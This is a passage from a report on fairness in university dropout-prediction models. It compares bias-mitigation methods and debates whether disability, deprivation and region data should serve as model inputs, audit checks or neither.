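Decoupled classifiers, the closest equivalent here to separate models, changed 23 predictions with students grouped by age and none with students grouped by gender or residency. The scores were already well calibrated, so a separate adjustment had little to correct. GetFair narrowed the gap in flag rates by flagging fewer domestic students, so it missed more struggling domestic students.

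#### Choosing the wrong group to favour

Reject option and bias mitigation both give more predictions of success to the disadvantaged group. The team's implementations treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. By residency, that was international students, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, so both methods widened the gap.

The team describes this as favouring the group that was already advantaged, which is true of the predictions but not of the help that follows. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the miss rate for that group from 56% to 77%. The published rates imply that about four in five of the 706 did not complete their programme, and these students would have been dropped from the advisers' list. Reject option flagged more domestic students and missed fewer of those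 who were struggling, so if a flag brings useful help, domestic students gained from a method meant to favour international students.

The team then reran both methods, treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed nothing. Reject option now moved domestic students off the list and international students onto it, and the miss rates became 50% and 46%. The two groups were much closer, but the rates imply about 230 more misses in total. This is partly because the method flagged about 300 fewer students, and partly because three times as many domestic as international students fail to complete, so a rise in the domestic miss rate affects more people.

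A British university could make the same mistake with deprivation if it used software that treats the smallest group as disadvantaged. The software would identify the right group where few students come from deprived areas, but where most do, it would treat students from better-off areas as disadvantaged.

#### Flagging half the students

Conformal prediction came closest to equal flag rates, by flagging about half of each group. It also missed far fewer struggling students than any other method, as almost any system would if it flagged half the intake. The team estimates that advisers can handle flag rates of about 8–25%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. A university might accept flagging that many students if a flag triggered only an automatic email.

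The team chose the 50% target themselves. A target of 18%, about the share of all students that the original model flagged, would stay within the advisers' capacity. But it would flag about a quarter fewer domestic students, even though 34% of domestic students do not complete, compared with 16% of international students.

#### Fairness theatre

The bias-score method was meant to bring the groups' false-alarm rates within 5 points of each other. It did the most damage when the team grouped students by gender.

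| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Misses | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| Flagged | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |

The false-alarm gap nearly disappeared because the method flagged very few students. It changed 4,842 predictions, nearly all from "at risk" to "will succeed", and the rates imply that about 3,400 of those students did not complete.

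Men and women were only 3.5 points apart to begin with, so they already met the target. The likely trigger was a third group of 42 students not recorded as male or female. The model had wrongly flagged six of the 18 who succeeded. If so, the method took thousands of students off the list because of six false alarms. A university that required equal rates for disabled students in each region would be setting targets for groups just as small.

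The team calls it "fairness theatre" when the measures on a college's dashboard come closer together while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't imply that anyone intends to deceive, and it doesn't cover methods that change almost nothing, such as the decoupled classifiers, since those leave the dashboard as it was. A college could spot the problem by checking the number of students flagged and the miss rate for each group alongside the measure it is trying to equalise.

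The team dropped a seventh method, xOrder, because it works only with two groups. It therefore couldn't handle ten deprivation bands or 13 regions either. Even with just two groups, domestic and international students, the team estimated that it would take months to run on the college's full data.

One proposal is for colleges to negotiate more control before they buy a system. A contract could require the vendor to disclose who was in the training data and how it chose the inputs, allow regular audits, and give the college the right to have the model retrained when its student population changes. Colleges may struggle to get these terms because a few vendors dominate the market and many institutions lack the staff to judge a vendor's claims about fairness. The right to audit is also of little use if a college has nobody who can do the audit.

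## Should each attribute be an input, a check or neither?

Once marks and clicks are available, leaving out deprivation, disability and region usually reduces a model's accuracy only slightly, so accuracy alone can't settle whether a university should use them. The university can use an attribute as an input, keep it out of the model and use it only to compare misses and false alarms between groups, or do neither. Some researchers favour a compromise in which the attribute limits how the model trains but isn't used to score new students.

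The debate has mostly been about race in American schools and universities. Baker and colleagues cite a 2020 review of educational data-mining papers that analyse demographic data. About half use the data as a model input, and almost as many use it to check a model. Companies are divided too. PowerSchool, which sells student-record software to schools, includes demographic data in its risk predictions, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus leave it out.

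### The case for including them

Yu and colleagues found that their four background attributes did not improve accuracy, but they still recommend including them. They argue that students from some groups face worse conditions, and that a model should be able to take this into account. They write that deliberately leaving the attributes out can look like a "colorblind" ideology, which critics call racist because it helps to preserve existing inequality.

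They also see it as a benefit of including the attributes that groups with higher dropout rates moved slightly down the risk ranking. But students lower in the ranking are less likely to get a call, so the change would be an improvement only if the model without the attributes had been overstating these groups' risk and raising too many false alarms.

Another argument, which Yu and colleagues take from work on college admissions, is that the same record can mean different things for different students. A blind student who downloads the course materials to use with a screen reader may make few clicks, for example, and a model that includes the disability flag could learn that this is less worrying for that student. But the flag in most datasets covers every kind of disability, so a model trained on it would make the same allowance for a student with depression who has stopped studying.

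### The case for using them only as a check

Baker and colleagues partly accept the argument about colour-blindness. If a school punishes Black pupils more harshly and its model uses suspensions but not race, a head teacher may conclude that badly behaved pupils drop out and never look at the punishments. But Baker and colleagues argue that including race can do harm too, because staff may take it to mean that the pupil's culture is to blame or that the school can do nothing. Nobody seems to have measured which misreading is more common. Baker and colleagues suggest testing staff beliefs before and after several months of using a system.

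Their main objection is that staff can't act on a background attribute. Two students may face similar disadvantages, but one misses classes to care for a relative and the other has lost interest. They need different help, and a tutor can't tell which from the disadvantage alone. Including an attribute can also reduce the weight a model gives to inputs that staff could act on, such as attendance.

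This crowding-out could be a particular problem for disability. If students with long-term conditions often hand in work late before they fail, a model with the disability flag may put some weight on the flag and less on lateness. Students with undeclared disabilities also hand in work late but have no flag, so their estimated risk falls and the model misses more of them. Baker and colleagues describe the same effect for small ethnic groups that have no category of their own in the data.

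Background data can also lead a model to rate a struggling student as low-risk. *Fairness Theatre* describes an invented international student who is struggling in his third language. Earlier international students mostly completed their courses, so the model rates him as likely to succeed, and his adviser learns of him only when he fails to register for the next term.

Baker and colleagues also warn of "demographic destiny", meaning that the attribute keeps a student's risk high whatever the student or the school does. This is partly right, because the attribute always adds to the student's score, but the score still falls as the student's work improves. Suppose living in a deprived area multiplies the odds of failing by 1.5. A student with a 40% risk based on their work alone gets a score of 50%. If their work improves enough to cut that risk to 10%, the score falls to about 14%, and the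 penalty shrinks from ten points to about four. If the university improves results for the whole group, retraining on later students will reduce the multiplier, but only after those students' results are in.

Yu and colleagues, writing before this critique, acknowledged that it may be unfair to label students at risk from their first day because of their group. They responded that including the attributes slightly narrowed the gaps in risk scores between groups in their data.

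Supporters of including the attributes can also reply that a model may still infer them from other data if they are left out. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) makes this point about location, which can carry information about protected characteristics. Baker and colleagues address this problem by distinguishing proxies from mediators. Background affects a mediator, which in turn affects results. Poverty may cause absences, for example, and absences lead to dropout whether or not a pupil is poor, so absences can stay in the model. A proxy predicts results only because it identifies the group. Their example is the cheese that the US government once gave to poor families. A model with poverty removed could still identify poor families from a record of who received the cheese.

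They would still accept background inputs where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice, as with a tool that recommends activities. For models that identify students at risk, they ask developers to use these inputs sparingly and to justify them.

### Constraints as a middle position

A constraint is a condition the finished model has to meet, such as equal miss rates for disabled and non-disabled students. To apply it, the analyst needs to know which past students were disabled, but the university doesn't have to give the model each new student's status.

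Cost-sensitive classification is one way to apply a constraint. For example, a model without the disability flag might miss 40% of the disabled students who fail and 30% of the others who fail. The analyst gives each miss among past disabled students more weight in training, and increases that weight until the two rates match. Baker and colleagues call such methods promising but know of few uses in predicting dropout.

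However, the model can close the gap only through other inputs. In this example, it might put more weight on requests for extensions, because disabled students who fail often make them. A disabled student who never asks for an extension gains nothing, and a non-disabled student who asks for several is more likely to get a false alarm. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) cites simulations in which similar constraints led to unequal treatment within groups. It also cites a proof that, for yes-or-no predictions, such a model implicitly relies on an estimate of each person's group. The paper concerns constraints that equalise predictions, but the extension example suggests that constraints on errors can have the same weakness.

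If a flag leads only to an offer of help, flagging the student who asks for extensions unnecessarily does little harm. The university should still ask whether inferring a disability indirectly is better than using one the student has declared.

Baker and colleagues think that constraining a model to have equal error rates across groups is unlikely to mislead staff, but that constraining it to flag the same share of each group could. If 50% of students from deprived areas fail and 35% of others do, equal flag rates would make the two groups look equally in need of help.

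### Asking why an attribute predicts the result

Cohausz and colleagues generally favour leaving background out, but they want developers to think through how each attribute affects results before deciding. They describe several causal patterns, which the examples in this table adapt to the three attributes.

| How the attribute is connected to the result | Example | What happens if the university removes it |
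|---|---|---|
| It affects the result directly | A marker gives lower grades to students known to be disabled | Accuracy falls, but the model no longer repeats the marker's bias |
| It works through another input | Students from deprived areas do more paid work and submit less coursework | Little changes, because the coursework data already reflect the difference |
| It affects the result and also an input that has no effect of its own | A bursary code appears only on the records of students from deprived areas | Little changes until the university removes the code too |
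| It distorts an input that also reflects effort | Poor broadband in one region reduces clicks | The model may raise more false alarms in that region |

In the last case, removing the attribute makes the model less fair. Cohausz and colleagues think they may have found an example in Portuguese school data that include each pupil's travel time to school. The lowest average predicted grade of any travel-time group was 87% of the highest when the model used 17 background fields, and 80% when it didn't. But this ratio fell by only two percentage points in a simpler model, and the test removed all 17 fields at once, so the result is weak evidence about travel time.

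The two papers disagree about whether to include the attributes when doing so doesn't change accuracy. Cohausz and colleagues object that including them can give two students with the same marks and activity different predictions. Yu and colleagues could answer that the two students aren't alike if one has had to work under worse conditions. Answering the causal question is the only way to tell whether the difference corrects a misleading record or adds a stereotype.

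Cohausz and colleagues admit that researchers rarely know the true causal pattern. A university can still test parts of that pattern. If it suspects that region matters because of distance to tutorials, it can add distance to the model and see whether region still makes a difference.

### Disability

The objection that staff can't act on the attribute is weakest for disability, because a disability can point to a specific adjustment, such as captions or a later deadline. But the adjustment depends on what the student needs, which a yes/no flag doesn't record. The OU has kept a separate profile of each disabled student's requirements. A university with such a profile can offer the adjustments as soon as the student declares a disability, whatever their predicted risk. A prediction helps only if it identifies disabled students whose support isn't working, and missed work or inactivity may identify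 them just as well.

Students may also object to this use of the information. Someone who declares dyslexia to get extra time in exams hasn't necessarily agreed to a higher risk score. If the university asks for consent and some students refuse, the model has to treat them as non-disabled or as a separate group. Counting them as non-disabled makes the comparison between disabled and non-disabled students less accurate, and putting them in a separate group uses their refusal as a predictor.

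The argument about hidden inequality applies strongly to disability, because treating everyone identically often disadvantages disabled students. But that is a reason to give them different support, which a university can do without a disability flag in its model. If the videos on one course have no captions, an audit of results by disability would lead the university to the problem, whereas raising each deaf student's risk score would not fix it.

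### Deprivation

A deprivation band might prompt an offer of financial help, but it describes an area of about 1,500 people rather than an individual student. Records of grants and bursaries are a better guide to which students are short of money. The University of West London (2018) excludes most financial data from learning analytics (the use of student data to improve learning) but allows information from the Student Loans Company and its own bursary records.

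A socio-economic label can group together students with very different outcomes. Crowson (2018), in *Using Data to Support Individual Students*, reports the share of Nottingham Trent University students who got a first or upper second, the two highest classes of degree. The share was 64% for students in the university's widening-participation group, which covers disadvantaged backgrounds, and 75% for the rest. Within the widening-participation group, it was 69% for students who had taken A-levels, the usual academic route into university, and 52% for those with vocational BTEC qualifications. This 17-point gap is larger than the 11-point gap between the two groups. Students outside the group with BTECs did worse (62%) than students inside it with A-levels.

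The argument that models should reflect structural inequality fits deprivation well, since the index measures local conditions. It supports using the deprivation band for decisions about groups, such as which areas should receive information about hardship grants. That decision doesn't require individual risk scores.

### Region

Region might reflect problems with travel or internet access, or the lack of a nearby tutorial, and a university could respond to each of these. The region code doesn't show which applies to a particular student, but asking about travel time or broadband would. If an audit finds that a model misses more students in one region, the university can look for a shared cause there, such as cancelled tutorials.

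Region can also stand for government policy. A student's postcode determined which fee rules applied at the OU, according to The Open University's *Ethical use of Student Data for Learning Analytics Policy FAQs* (2014). A model could therefore learn that students in one nation stay on because their fees are lower, and keep lowering their predicted risk after the fees rise. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) similarly warns that a model trained on students from different policy periods learns from signs of the policy that may not hold for the next intake.

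Region may also have no predictive value. A model can still give some weight to chance differences between 13 region codes, which would be enough to move a few students across the cut-off for no good reason. Region is the hardest of the three attributes to justify as an input, unless a university knows why it matters and can't measure the cause directly.

### Two universities' designs

In the mid-2010s, Nottingham Trent and the OU gave their students different accounts of how they used background data. Nottingham Trent University's *Using Student Data in Higher Education* (2016) says the university uses background details mainly to check its progress against targets, and adds, "We do not use this data for the purposes of learning analytics." The OU's 2014 FAQs describe a model that identifies students from "their characteristics or study behaviours". They list disability, ethnicity, occupation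 and the deprivation index among the data potentially available, but say analysts had so far used only a small part of the data, so the list doesn't prove that any one field was in a model.

| | Nottingham Trent, 2016–18 | Open University, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Background in the risk measure? | No | Yes, though the FAQs don't specify which fields |
| Background visible to tutors? | Yes | Yes, except sensitive data such as health and ethnicity |
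| Could students opt out? | No | No |
| Could students see their own results? | Yes, on a dashboard | Not yet |

Nottingham Trent kept background out of the calculation but showed it to staff. Crowson presents this as a benefit, because staff can tailor their help. But a tutor's assumptions about that background can still affect what happens after an alert. At the OU, a tutor was less likely to stereotype a student by ethnicity or disability, but couldn't tell whether either had affected the prediction.

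Nottingham Trent bases its alerts on students' behaviour. TASO lists seven data sources, including online logins, attendance, library loans and entry to buildings. An alert is triggered when a student uses none of them for ten consecutive days in term, or 14 days after the first year. Crowson argues for targeting behaviour "rather than (or as well as)" characteristics because engagement had by far the strongest link with success, and because students from the groups the university wanted to help were more often disengaged. In 2015–16, 9% of first-years whose usual engagement rating was low went on to the second year, compared with 92% of those rated good. The progression gap between widening-participation students and others was much smaller, at 7.2 points over five years.

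The comparison exaggerates the value of early alerts. Crowson's engagement rating covers the whole year, so a student could have a low rating because they left in November. But Foster and Siddle's comparison of the alerts with demographic data also favoured the alerts.

This design can't flag anyone before term starts, and it will miss a student who logs in every day but doesn't understand the work. It can also raise false alarms for students who study from printed or downloaded material. The OU's approach could in principle flag a new student before their first click, but it would have to rely on background when no other information is available. The published accounts of the two systems give no figures for misses or false alarms by group, so they don't show which works better for disabled or deprived students.

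### Codes of practice

In July 2023 the Open University (OU) replaced its 2014 policy with its *Data Ethics Policy*, which covers artificial intelligence and other large-scale data science meant to prompt action towards particular people. The policy doesn't specify which attributes staff may use. Staff who propose a new use of data must follow a process for assessing its ethical effects and refer it to a Data Ethics Group where necessary. The policy's fairness principle commits the university to minimising unintended disadvantage and mitigating bias. This is more flexible than a fixed list, but students can no longer tell from the policy alone whether their disability or postcode might affect a prediction. They have to rely on what the university publishes about each project. An earlier OU leaflet for students, *Using information to support student learning*, was more direct, saying that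 the university should "guard against stereotyping".

Many British universities also draw on guidance from Jisc, a non-profit body that provides their digital services. Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics* dates from 2015, and the current version takes account of the UK's newer data protection law. It has several implications for the three attributes:

- Universities should get students' consent before collecting or using special category data, such as most disability records.
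- They should use the minimum data necessary. A deprivation band or region code that adds nothing to the predictions would fail this test as an input.
- Students should normally be able to see the labels attached to them.
- Universities should make sure that labels don't bias staff or reinforce discriminatory attitudes.

Jisc's rule on consent goes further than the law, which allows universities to use health data for equality monitoring on other grounds.

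Universities set different limits on this data. The University of Strathclyde's *Learning Analytics Policy* includes demographic data, but describes it as part of the information staff receive about whole modules, programmes and the institution. Sheffield Hallam University's *Data Usage* allows the use of disability and ethnicity data only where there is a clear lawful basis. The University of West London excludes records of contact with student services unless the student expressly consents. This removes a likely proxy for the disability flag, since repeated contact with a disability adviser would reveal much the same information.

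### Keeping the data for audits

A university can leave an attribute out of the model and still collect it. Baker and colleagues and Cohausz and colleagues both want universities to keep background data to check for unfairness. Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* adds that combining background data with engagement data lets universities find gaps between groups and see whether their efforts to close them are working.

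An invented example shows what a university loses when its model doesn't use the disability flag. Suppose 300 students fail, 50 of whom have a declared disability.

| | Students who fail | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared disability | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| No declared disability | 250 | 60 | 24% |
| All | 300 | 80 | 27% |

A university that has stopped collecting the disability flag can see only the overall figure of 27%, and cannot see that its model misses disabled students far more often.

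If a university stopped collecting these attributes, staff could still look up deprivation bands and region codes from old addresses. They couldn't easily recover disability, because marks and online activity reveal very little about who is disabled. If the university started collecting disability data again in 2027, it would have to wait until about 2030 to audit predictions of who completes a three-year degree.

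Asking for consent can also distort an audit. Suppose 30 of the 50 disabled students in the example agree to the use of their data, and the model misses 9 of those 30 and 11 of the 20 who refuse. The audit would report a miss rate of 30% for disabled students when the true rate is 40%. A university that relies on the equality-monitoring rules instead can include everyone who has declared a disability.

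Baker and colleagues write that using demographic data in audits poses none of the risks they identify with using it as a model input. Audits still carry a privacy risk, because somebody has to hold the data. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises organisations to settle the legal basis, purpose, access, retention period and level of anonymity before they start. A university could let a small team link the attributes to the predictions, hide the attributes from tutors and publish only counts.

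A check is useful only if the university acts on the results, and some responses make the attribute an input after all. If the university lowers the cut-off for students with a declared disability, their status helps determine who gets a flag, even though the model never used it. That may be reasonable when a flag brings only help. The university could also look for an input that explains the misses, such as an adjustment that a student requested and never received.

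Audits also leave out people who never entered the data. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls this "unobserved discrimination" and recommends extending evaluation to recruitment and access. For an early-warning model, the audit would also examine who never enrolled and which students dropped out before the model scored them.

When a university buys its model, the vendor may choose the inputs. The Ontario college in *Fairness Theatre* built its models on a commercial platform, where data scientists could add new data but couldn't adjust the algorithms that the platform selected. A college in either position can still check the flags it receives against its own records of disability, deprivation and region, if it has kept those records.
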